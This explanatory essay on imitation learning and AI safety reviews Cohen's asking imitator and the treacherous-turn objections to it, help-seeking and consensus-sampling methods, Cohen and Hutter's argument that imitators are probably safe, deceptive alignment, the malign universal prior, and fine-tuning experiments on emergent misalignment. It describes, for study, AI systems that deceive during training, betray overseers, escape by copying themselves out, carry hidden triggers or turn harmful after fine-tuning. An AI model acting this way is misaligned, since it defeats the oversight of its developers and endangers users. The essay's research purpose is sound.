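In February 2021, Michael Cohen announced this work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The inner alignment problem is that training may produce a system with a goal different from the one it was trained for. In an imitator, one of the models of the demonstrator could be a planner that predicts her correctly for years so that the imitator gives it more weight, then makes a false prediction when acting on it would most benefit the planner. Researchers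 call this a *treacherous turn*.

If a treacherous model proposes a catastrophic action, but the true model is in the top set and gives that action zero probability, then the action's lowest probability across the set is zero and the imitator asks the demonstrator instead. The demonstrator's answer is then evidence against the treacherous model. The imitator asks less often over time but still asks when the models disagree, so this defence works however late a treacherous model proposes such an action.

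Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the imitator a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that Bayesian updating serves as the training process here. It selects among models that may themselves be planners and could select a bad one, which the algorithm prevents with some probability. Hubinger withdrew the objection but still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, searches locally and ends with one model that was easy to find, rather than keeping a ranked list of models that includes the true one and uses its predictions.

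Vanessa Kosoy, whose earlier work also used the idea of asking for help under uncertainty, was more hopeful. She suggested that developers could train several networks from different random starting points and treat them as the top set. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Vlad Mikulik also thought the networks might share errors, and that none of them might resemble the demonstrator, but would still feel safer with several models than with one. Cohen agreed that the networks might share errors and said that he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

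#### How many questions would treachery cost?

Paul Christiano raised the concern that the imitator may have to ask for help too often. He described a case with N models, one of them true, in which the imitator has to ask at each of N decisions. Something similar happens if each false model makes a harmful prediction at a different time, because each question then rules out only one of them. The number of questions grows with 1/w, and Christiano guessed that w for a real person is below 2^(−10¹⁴).

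Cohen agreed that the worst case was possible but thought it unrealistic. He argued that each early observation should eliminate at least half of the models ranked above the true one, because most of them predict badly. That would leave only models that predict well at first but betray later, so the amount of help the imitator needs would depend on their combined weight compared with the true model's.

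Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions if the demonstrator never varies her actions. Here ε is an upper limit on the total starting weight of the malign models, and δ is a lower limit on the starting weight of the true model. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If the true model is a trillion bits long, a malign model only 100 bits shorter, or one part in ten billion, would have 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Cohen expected the true model to be shorter, since a malign one has to compute both the honest answer and when to depart from it, but neither he nor Christiano had a proof.

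#### A turn that every model takes together

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman constructed a case in which the algorithm fails. One of 10¹⁰ equally weighted models is the true demonstrator, and the others are planners with different goals. The planners know that the demonstrator keeps a hammer ready to smash the machine if it misbehaves, so they predict her perfectly until she is distracted, and then they all choose to kill her.

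With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds 10,000 of the 10¹⁰ models, and the true one is very unlikely to be among them. The models in the top set all agree, so the imitator doesn't ask, and the demonstrator dies. Holtman added that any later question would go to the dead demonstrator, and the imitator would learn from her silence to do nothing.

With α = 10⁻¹¹, all 10¹⁰ models are in the top set, including the true one, and the imitator asks for help instead of killing her. Holtman then agreed that the approach provably solves the problem when α is small enough, "for certain values of 'the inner alignment problem'". That qualification of the title seems right. The theorem protects against a treacherous model that acts through its predictions, even if almost every other model is treacherous too, but only when the list includes an honest model and α is small enough to keep that model in the top set.

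The theorem doesn't address two objections. Kosoy noted that a malign model might do damage through the physical side effects of running it on a computer, without making a false prediction. Adam Shimi thought the paper's title was misleading because an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers would have a strong incentive to abandon it for anything more capable. Cohen agreed that imitators have this limit, and later work uses an imitator of this kind as the base policy for a reward-trained agent.

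### Cheaper ways to notice unfamiliar ground

Practical versions still ask for help when unsure but don't use the full posterior. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer in which a group of imitators hands control to the demonstrator when its members disagree enough. The group was more robust than a single imitator, but the environment restarted after each attempt.

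Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, replace the posterior with a measure of distance. Their agent has a mentor and acts in an environment that never resets. At each step a default learner proposes an action, and the agent checks whether the mentor, when asked, took that action in a situation within distance ε of the current one. If not, the agent asks the mentor. It can handle Hutter's two worlds, where the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent ruin, because it can ask before it takes that action.

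Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average shortfall in reward against the mentor goes to zero as the time available grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Their proof assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1 mm spot is not, measuring similarity in millimetres will mislead the agent. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need that description, only some way to tell how far a new situation is from those it has seen.

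The price is many questions when situations vary in many ways. For T steps and n dimensions, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, that gives the following for a million steps:

| Dimensions | Questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

An email has far more than 100 relevant features. The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class (realizability).

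A mentor may not be available. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can decline to act instead of asking for help. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions but may fail badly elsewhere. It can learn when to act if its inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot explore safely, and no method can succeed.

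### Agreement between whole models

Language models make another approach possible, because they can compute the probability of any text they might produce. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. (Here s is a count of models, not the large number in the theorems above.) The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all k. If it rejects R answers in a row, it returns no answer.

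With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the asking imitator's rule, except that it stays silent instead of asking a question. For models A and B from the email example, it would offer a phone call 50% of the time, give a discount 10% of the time and decline 40% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, under any definition of "unsafe". Suppose R is 10 and three of five coding models each have a one-in-a-million chance of planting a security hole. The overall chance is then at most one in 100,000, even if the other two models plant a hole every time. This could help with holes that nobody can find by reading the code. The method also doesn't assume realizability, since no model has to match a true demonstrator, but it needs several models that are already safe.

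The safe models' answers must also overlap. For each answer, the algorithm averages the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. If these averages add up to 0.3 over all answers, ten attempts all fail 2.8% of the time. If they add up to 0.01, all ten fail 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because two models can word the same answer differently. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. When every attempt has failed, it tosses a coin to decide whether to return one of the better-supported answers it had rejected.

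The method works best against faults that the models don't share. An attacker who hides a trigger in one or two of the five coding models gains little, because the others still give the harmful answer a low probability. But some prompts that bypass safety training work on many models, whoever trained them. Given such a prompt, all five may agree on the harmful answer, and the algorithm will then output it.

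## Could an imitator contain a planner with goals of its own?

Language models and most other imitators lack the asking imitator's guard against treacherous models, so it matters whether a treacherous planner would arise inside them at all. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that one probably wouldn't, or at least not one that causes human extinction.

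They argue that an imitator that took control of humanity and let everybody die would be a terrible imitation of a human, because no human has ever taken total control and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An advanced learner should be good at imitation. Training pushes the system to become indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain, step by step, how that push fails.

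### Unwilling or unable?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed with its conclusion but called the argument weak. Nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, the commenter argued, so we have no data on what people would do with that much power. The commenter thought imitators were likely to be safe because they wouldn't become powerful enough, but added that a lack of power is a poor guarantee of safety in the long run.

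Another commenter answered that most people don't want that much, and that somebody with $10 million would do better for their family by investing it in index funds than by risking it to reach $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's resources. The critic replied that it would be surprising if fewer than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and spend it freely.

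The criticism weakens the half of the argument about control. An imitator with an ordinary person's abilities can't take over the world, no matter what it wants. But if its abilities are far greater, the argument depends on the claim that very few people would accept extinction. That claim seems right, and the critic was "pretty confident" of it, but it is a guess about a situation no human has been in.

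An imitator that is easy to tell apart from a human might also not be caught in time. An assistant could copy ten million emails perfectly and then send one that begins a takeover, and its average error would still be tiny. A random slip wouldn't be enough, though, because taking over the world needs a long run of well-chosen actions, and something inside the imitator would have to plan them. Cohen and Hutter answer six accounts of where such a planner might come from. They restate each account in their own words, and some of the restatements differ from the originals.

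### A goal for directing attention

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is about oracles, not imitators. People kept proposing a superintelligent AI that would only answer questions and so wouldn't need goals. Yudkowsky replied that it would need goals to decide how to think, because it would have to plan what to learn, choose one answer from a vast number and improve its own code.

Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. To predict how the employee will answer a lawyer's letter, a very good imitator may have to choose whether to think about the contract, the last dispute, or how busy she is that week. Some part of the imitator makes these choices, with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control of humanity and its resources (every computer on Earth could work on the prediction), so this part would try to get control.

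They point out that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which gives a planner less reason to take over anything. But their main reply concerns what this part, the attention director, would believe about its own choices. It could use either of two models:

- In the small model, a choice changes which calculation runs next, and then a prediction comes out. Nothing else happens.
- In the Earth model, a choice changes the memory of a particular computer on Earth, which may affect other things on Earth.

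Both models fit everything the attention director has experienced, because its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation. The small model is simpler, so a good learner will prefer it, and a director that adopts it will not know that it could affect the outside world. An unusual calculation might disturb something outside the machine, but engineers work hard to prevent such leaks in normal operation, and the director has no reason to look for the first one.

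Cohen and Hutter say the director needs a longer model to compare its choices than to predict people, even though predicting people already requires knowing a lot about Earth, and Earth contains the computer. A description of Earth includes only the choice that the director actually makes. To work out what would follow from the other choices, the director also needs a rule for finding the right computer in the description and altering that computer's memory to match each choice. The laws of physics don't supply this rule, so it adds to the length of the model.

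This is consistent with Cohen's case against reward maximisers, which holds that a robot in the real world can easily add the sensor hypothesis. The robot's actions move things on Earth, so its model already connects its actions to those things, whereas the attention director's choices have never had any such effect.

The reply works well for an imitator that learned from a fixed archive and makes each prediction in one sealed calculation. It is weaker for a predictor that can search the web or query the firm's database while making a prediction. That predictor's choices have visible effects outside the calculation, and it may need something like the Earth model to interpret the results. Yudkowsky's oracle is closer to this second kind of predictor because it gathers its own information.

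### Planning like a person, or as well as possible

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should end up approximating the process behind human decisions, including planning. But the approximation won't be exact, and a planner that is slightly wrong may be dangerous. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, and an imitator copies the planning without the limit.

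In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, "achieve X as well as possible" is often simpler than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator may learn the first. The best way to achieve X typically involves taking control of everything.

They reply that the examples rule this out. People agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, and engineers make ever smaller chips, but nobody takes over the world first to make sure they succeed. The argument seems plausible only because "competence" means careful human work when we look at the examples, but world domination when we imagine the imitator acting. Even if everything people did in a few contexts were optimal, "act like a human" would still describe the whole archive more simply than "act like a human, except in contexts A, B and C, where you act optimally".

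An example shows how strong this reply is for a universal learner. Suppose that leaving out the employee's planning limit makes a program 10 bits shorter, which gives it 1,024 times the weight of the accurate program. If the unlimited planner gives each of her actual replies half the probability that the accurate program does, the two have equal weight after ten emails, and after thirty the planner has about a millionth of the accurate program's weight.

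This works only if the two programs disagree somewhere in the archive. They may not, if the planning limit matters only when somebody has an opportunity the employee never had, such as sole control of the firm's bank account. Krueger's own example is still possible in that case. Krueger was also unsure how much the problem matters, and noted that the approximation might be good enough, or that developers could restrict the learner to models that can't plan.

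### A character in a story

In Branwen's (2022) short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a model called HQU reads an old dialogue about a treacherous AI named Clippy and finds that the idea "I am Clippy" slightly improves its predictions. It gives the idea a probability of about 0.001%, and its choices begin to shift towards what Clippy would do. It takes those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability climbs to 0.1%. Soon HQU breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out.

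This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, and an imitator that treated its actions as interventions would not enter the loop. HQU also learns from reward in a huge range of tasks, so it is not a pure imitator. The deciding factor is its estimate that Clippy's plan would bring more reward than anything it has received before.

In Cohen and Hutter's version, which involves no reward, an imitator infers that its recent words belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, so it continues the story and takes over the world. They reply that an imitator learns from words that people on Earth wrote, and "people on Earth wrote this" is a better explanation than "this is happening inside a story" unless somebody deliberately starts such a story, as in their example of ChaosGPT. Even then, the imitator continues the text as a human author would, and no human author knows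 how to take over the world. An author can write that the machine seized the power grid, but that sentence contains no working plan, so sending it over the internet would not make it happen.

That argument is convincing for world domination, but much less so for smaller harms. HQU escapes by using a standard attack on a poorly written web form, and plenty of people could write out that attack in full. An assistant that continued such a story while connected to a real computer could carry out the attack. According to Cohen and Hutter, Branwen thinks the scenario is plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

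### A reasoning routine with nobody to use it

In a 2023 Twitter post about imitators, Yudkowsky argued that if a system can simulate a person doing mathematics or working out how to reach a goal, the ability to do those things exists somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, the routine that does this reasoning will discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to reach its goals.

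They reply that a planning routine has no goal until it is given one. It takes a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what the actions do, and it returns a plan. Suppose the employee has to buy computers for the office. To predict what she will type, the assistant may work out which emails and bank transfers would get them, but this doesn't send the emails or move the money. Producing a plan would be the same as carrying it out only if the available actions were "write these values into this computer's memory". Imitating the employee never requires the assistant to plan with those actions.

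They also think the routine would be unsuited to a takeover. An imitator has to reproduce human reasoning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy, and nobody has shown that simulating a planner with unlimited resources would help predict anything people do.

Yudkowsky's claim about ability seems right. An assistant with access to the firm's accounts will carry out the plans it predicts, but those are the plans the person it imitates would have made. The argument still lacks a reason why some other part of the imitator would use the planning routine for a different purpose. Later training on reward could provide one, but the system would then no longer be only an imitator.

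### Good behaviour only during training

These replies rely heavily on the examples to expose a planner. If a planner acts unlike the employee, the difference shows when she next writes an email, but the examples never expose a planner that copies her perfectly until training is over.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this possibility *deceptive alignment*. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. In each step of training, the network receives an email, and gradient descent nudges every parameter in the direction that would make the employee's actual reply more probable. Suppose a part of the network, the *subagent*, has a goal of its own, knows about these nudges and expects training to end. If it writes anything other than her reply, the nudges will change it and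 may remove its goal. So it copies her until the firm puts the assistant to work, and then pursues its own goal.

An honest network would work out what she would write and output that. The honest and deceptive networks could give the same probabilities on every email in the archive, so a bigger archive wouldn't help distinguish them. Unlike the program that waited for the "AUTO" tag, a deceptive network must work out for itself when training has ended.

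Cohen and Hutter say that they had to adapt this argument. The 2019 paper's examples are agents that learn from reward, and the paper claims only that deceptive alignment might happen. Hubinger has said that the paper's position covers any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter object that nobody should draw conclusions about one algorithm by studying another, though they are criticizing how people cite the paper, not the paper itself.

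#### What would the subagent have to believe?

For its plan to make sense, the subagent must believe that it is inside a program running on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. The argument assumes that a capable subagent will arrive at these beliefs because they are true.

Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in imitation training requires a subagent to have goals of its own. A subagent exists only because it helps the network to predict. Each prediction is a short calculation that takes in an email and outputs probabilities, and training doesn't favour a subagent that has goals for anything after that. Its training data has never included any effect of its outputs on the world, so it can model the world as a source of emails that it can't affect.

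The subagent also needs a view about what it is. The next training update will change the network slightly, and the subagent must regard the later version as itself, or at least care what that version does. Knowledge of physics doesn't settle whether the later version is the same agent. Existing planning programs don't need an answer, since they only compare the consequences of the available actions. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a full description of the deceptive subagent would be more complicated than proponents of the idea suggest.

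For an ideal Bayesian learner, we can calculate how much the extra complexity lowers the deceptive program's weight. If the goal and the beliefs add 40 bits to the honest program, the deceptive one starts with about a trillionth of the honest one's weight. That ratio stays the same throughout training because the two programs make the same predictions. Nobody can do this calculation for a neural network. Which of two equally accurate networks training produces depends on the procedure's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* says that researchers don't understand these biases well.

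The reply about beliefs is also weaker for language models than for an assistant that has seen only email. A language model's training text includes accounts of how developers train and use language models, and a network that predicts such text well must contain the relevant facts. It doesn't follow that any part of the network applies those facts to its own outputs. HQU's story depends on that step, and only experiments can show how readily it happens in real models.

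#### Would training wear the subagent away?

Cohen and Hutter's other reply applies whatever the subagent believes. A deceptive network must contain a part, which they call the *subimitator*, that works out what the employee would write. During training, the subagent does nothing useful except pass on the subimitator's answer.

Cohen and Hutter compare this with a scene from the television series *The Crown*. The new queen complains that her job is easy because she never decides anything, and her mother tells her how hard it is to have power and not use it. They side with the queen, because a rock could do a job that consists of never acting. They expect training to replace the subagent with a fixed "yes", or to put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions to the subimitator's answer.

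A clever subagent would want to keep its own parameters from changing. But training adjusts each of perhaps millions of parameters separately, and the subagent's only real choice is whether to pass on the answer. If it doesn't, the network predicts badly and the adjustments damage the subagent. Passing on the answer is therefore its only acceptable option, so it can't steer anything, however intelligent it is.

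Cohen and Hutter hedge this reply because it depends on how the network is built. If the network reuses parameters in several places or runs the same part repeatedly, the subagent and the subimitator may overlap. Their argument still applies to any parameters that belong only to the subagent. For a subagent wholly inside the subimitator, they offer the analogy of a network that can name the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it will get worse at naming artists as its parameters specialise in pictures. They expect the subagent to degrade in the same way, but they say this argument is not conclusive and they have more confidence in arguments that hold for any architecture.

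Even without shared parameters, the subagent's goal could take a long time to wear away. Gradient descent changes a parameter in proportion to how much a small change in it would alter the output. If the subagent says "yes" so firmly that a small change to its goal would never produce a "no", then gradient descent barely changes the parameters that hold the goal. Many training procedures also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which would eventually remove the goal. Competition from other tasks that could use the same parameters might remove it too.

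Neither reply rules out a deceptive imitator, but together they show that people who argue one could arise still have a lot to explain. They have less to explain when an agent learns from long-run reward, because that training favours a system that pursues later outcomes.

### Simulated beings and the universal prior

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns the universal predictor itself. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the predictor for which the argument would matter. A person spends a year thinking in a sealed room, and other people ask a universal predictor what that person will write at the end. The predictor is then a universal imitator, and people will act on its answer.

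The argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the very short programs that a universal predictor considers simulate whole universes with simple laws, and in some of those universes intelligent life appears.
2. The inhabitants may work out that somebody, somewhere, could be running their universe as a hypothesis about some data. Whatever their universe outputs would then count as a prediction.
3. They pick a data source that is likely to feed an important decision, such as the employee's email, and arrange for part of their universe to output a copy of it. They have to guess which source, so most of them fail, but a few are lucky.
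4. The programs that contain the lucky ones predict the data correctly, so they keep their weight.
5. At a crucial moment, these beings output a false prediction that serves their own interests, for instance one that leads people to build an AI that works for them.

Such a program could have more weight than the true explanation, because the true explanation isn't short either. It has to give the laws of physics and then point to one keyboard on one planet. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains that a universal predictor has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer. Its data could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so it takes many bits to single out a keyboard. The simulated beings are interested only in data that somebody uses to make decisions, which excludes stars and dust clouds, so their program needs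 fewer bits to point to the right source.

#### A shorter program without the beings

Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor's program can be just as short without the beings. It can contain the instruction "choose an important source of data" instead of "simulate a universe whose inhabitants choose an important source of data". It must then specify the employee's email among all the important sources, but the beings would have to do that too. The program without the beings makes the same predictions up to the crucial moment and never makes treacherous ones.

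Cohen had debated this with Christiano under Cohen (2021), *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, and guessed that the story about the beings would take 96 bits: 18 for a universe in which they appear, 18 for its output not starting before they do, 40 for their guess about which part of their world reaches the output, 15 for their decision to copy important data, and 5 for the betrayal. Cohen guessed that describing important data directly would take 30 bits. The table combines these guesses with invented numbers for pointing to the employee's email.

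| Explanation of the employee's email | Describing the kind of source | Pointing to her email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics and a keyboard on Earth | none | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Beings who copy important data | 96 bits | 380 bits | 476 bits |
| Important data, chosen directly | 30 bits | 380 bits | 410 bits |

The beings' program is 24 bits shorter than the ordinary explanation, so it gets about 17 million times as much weight, which is what Christiano worries about. But the direct program is 66 bits shorter than the beings' program and gets about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much weight, so the betrayal will hardly affect the predictor's output.

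Cohen's guesses were very rough. The 40 bits could have been anything from 18 to 150, and Cohen later lowered the figure to 25. Christiano proposed a different comparison, in which the program searches simulated worlds for a conspicuous signal that the inhabitants set up deliberately so that they don't have to guess how their world produces output. Cohen's first impression was that the descriptions of this search and of a search for important data would differ in length by at most 8 to 15 bits. The answer may therefore depend on a difference of a few bits between programs that nobody can write down.

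#### Can the beings control their output?

Cohen also doubts that the beings could carry out their plan. A program's output is separate from the world it simulates, and nothing inside that world shows how the two are connected. Cohen imagines a program with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and intelligence doesn't help the beings guess which is right.

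Christiano answers that the beings can try many channels at once. They could build a quadrillion cameras, write their message in star-sized clumps of matter, or run experiments at energies that never occur naturally. A rule for reading data out of a universe is more likely to pick up one of these than to pick up an ordinary camera on Earth, which nobody designed to be found. The honest program has to read its data from something like that ordinary camera, so Christiano thinks the beings have a large advantage, though the two did not settle the matter.

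Cohen and Hutter add that the argument proves too much. If simulated beings were the best explanation of the employee's email, they would also be the best explanation of everything we see, so we should believe that something like Descartes' demon is feeding us our experiences. Wyeth used to find a similar thought persuasive but came to think that the universal predictor could be more easily misled than we are. It assigns too low a probability to data from a keyboard, because it doesn't assume that it is part of a world with computers, and this error could lead it to strange explanations.

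Wyeth still thinks the other universe has to meet a lot of conditions. It needs simple laws, life that appears fairly early, enormous computing power, and inhabitants who care a great deal about influencing universes they will never visit. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

One commenter under Wyeth's essay suggested that the limit on a universal predictor's total error would provide protection. Another replied that a malign program can delay its one false prediction for any length of time. The second commenter is right. If an honest program and a malign one each hold half the weight, the false prediction adds only one bit to the predictor's error, well within a limit of several hundred bits. An imitator that acts on those predictions would still have a 50% chance of taking the action the malign program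 falsely predicted.

#### Does this apply to real imitators?

No computer can run the universal predictor. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that the simulated beings couldn't compute it either, because they live inside a computable program, and so they can't simulate the people who use the predictor. A commenter on the post replied that the beings only need to understand the predictor well enough to influence it, and that some algorithms solve the same problem with far less computation than others. But the commenter granted that a malign hypothesis has to use a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it.

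This restriction is severe for language models, which do a limited amount of calculation for each word, too little to simulate a universe with a civilisation in it. Christiano claims only that the argument might apply to the advanced systems people eventually build, not that it probably does.

Simulated beings could mislead AIXI just as easily, because it relies on the same universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, goes further and holds that a more general argument can replace this one without relying on the universal prior. If Christiano is right, we have reason to distrust universal predictors, but not to prefer a goal-driven agent that relies on one.

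### Lighter rules for imitators?

Cohen and Hutter conclude that imitators pose a small risk of extinction, unlike long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They want regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planners but treat imitators differently, because they worry that the effort will stall if the same rules heavily burden safer algorithms.

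Whether "small" is justified depends on who has the burden of proof. Finding faults in six arguments doesn't show that no other argument succeeds. Cohen and Hutter can accept that because they think their simple argument makes safety the default, and it does for imitators with roughly human abilities. The objection about ability and will makes that default less secure for much more capable imitators. Their conclusion also covers only extinction. An imitator of a swindler would still commit fraud, which a regulator may have good reasons to care about.

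The bigger practical problem is that firms rarely deploy pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover an assistant that has been trained on reward, so an exemption for imitators could stop applying as soon as that training begins.

Even a rule that covered only reward-trained systems would miss some goal-driven ones. Douglas and colleagues' card-playing model became goal-driven just by imitating its own wins. A model that copies the outputs of a reward-trained model is also an imitator. The simple argument applies to neither model, because it depends on the examples coming from people. A regulator using this argument would therefore have to check who or what produced the examples, and whether anybody had selected them for success.

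## What trained language models show about generalising from examples

Developers often *fine-tune* a trained language model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. In *supervised fine-tuning*, each example pairs a prompt with the reply the model should give. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as closely related to behavioural cloning. Supervised fine-tuning gives researchers a simple way to test how imitation generalises, because they can choose the examples and then ask the model about something else.

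### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

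Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. They trained one on the same requests answered with secure code. They trained the other on the same insecure code, but with users who gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a course on computer security. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is more informative because it learned to write the same code as the misaligned model.

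An imitator that tries to work out who wrote its examples would behave like this. Suppose it considers three kinds of writer, with invented numbers:

| Writer | Starting weight | Chance of an unrequested security hole | Weight after ten replies with holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and well-meaning | 98.9% | 1% | almost 0% |
| Harmful in code, well-meaning elsewhere | 1% | 90% | 91% |
| Harmful everywhere | 0.1% | 90% | 9% |

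The last two writers predict the code equally well, so 6,000 examples can't separate them any better than ten can. The imitator will keep answering about 9% of unrelated questions as a harmful person would. But if the user asks for a security hole, all three writers will supply one, so their weights don't change. Betley and colleagues suggested much the same explanation for their second control, that a reader can make sense of the code without assuming its author meant harm.

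The control turned out to be less clean than it first looked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they reworded the questions to sound like a teacher preparing a class, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. (GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.) They found the same pattern when they diluted bad examples with good ones, or trained on good ones afterwards:

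| Training examples | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | To questions that resemble the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
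| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | close to 0% | 0.41% |

In the rows with insecure code, the test prompts resembled the training data only in asking for the answer as text inside a Python program. The good conversations are evidence against a writer who is harmful everywhere, but not against one who is harmful only when the prompt looks like code. Training likewise failed to rule out the email assistant that insulted clients on complaints tagged "AUTO". A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would pass all of these models.

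The difference between the effects of requested and unrequested insecure code can also disappear. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the versions trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on insecure code requested for teaching did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code was unrequested, but that difference did not show up in the model's behaviour.

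### Is it a persona?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also produced it. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

They then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of similar patterns in four open models. They searched a million web documents of the kind used in pre-training, and the best matches included recurring stories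 about villains and domination.

On this account, the bad examples bring out a character that the model had already learned from human writing. This makes the imitator's failure easier to understand and more limited, since a villain copied from people's stories is limited to what their authors knew. It is also some evidence against relying on the good character of whoever supplies the fine-tuning examples, because the model can also draw on examples in the writing it learned from before fine-tuning.

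To test the persona account, Nadaf gave the Qwen model identical replies, telling it once that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that difference throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking a random part of the activity of the same size changed nothing. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs this part of its activity to learn the bad behaviour at all, but not that it could learn to give the bad advice without becoming more broadly misaligned.

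Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote advice as code without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such link with distance, so Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch on a persona.

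Li and colleagues' result fits an imitator that acts by analogy, applying the bad pattern most often to cases that resemble its examples. But the result could also come from a persona that emerges more strongly when prompts resemble those examples, and Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved somewhat like that. Li and colleagues have the stronger evidence about where misalignment will appear, but the persona account better explains why a lesson about cars should lead to bank robbery.

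The size of these effects depends on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good replies. They scored the change from 0 (no change) to 1 (as bad as possible). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size, and the controls stayed near zero. Ministral also lost general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model untouched, so its low score may partly reflect the method. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

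### Examples that look harmless

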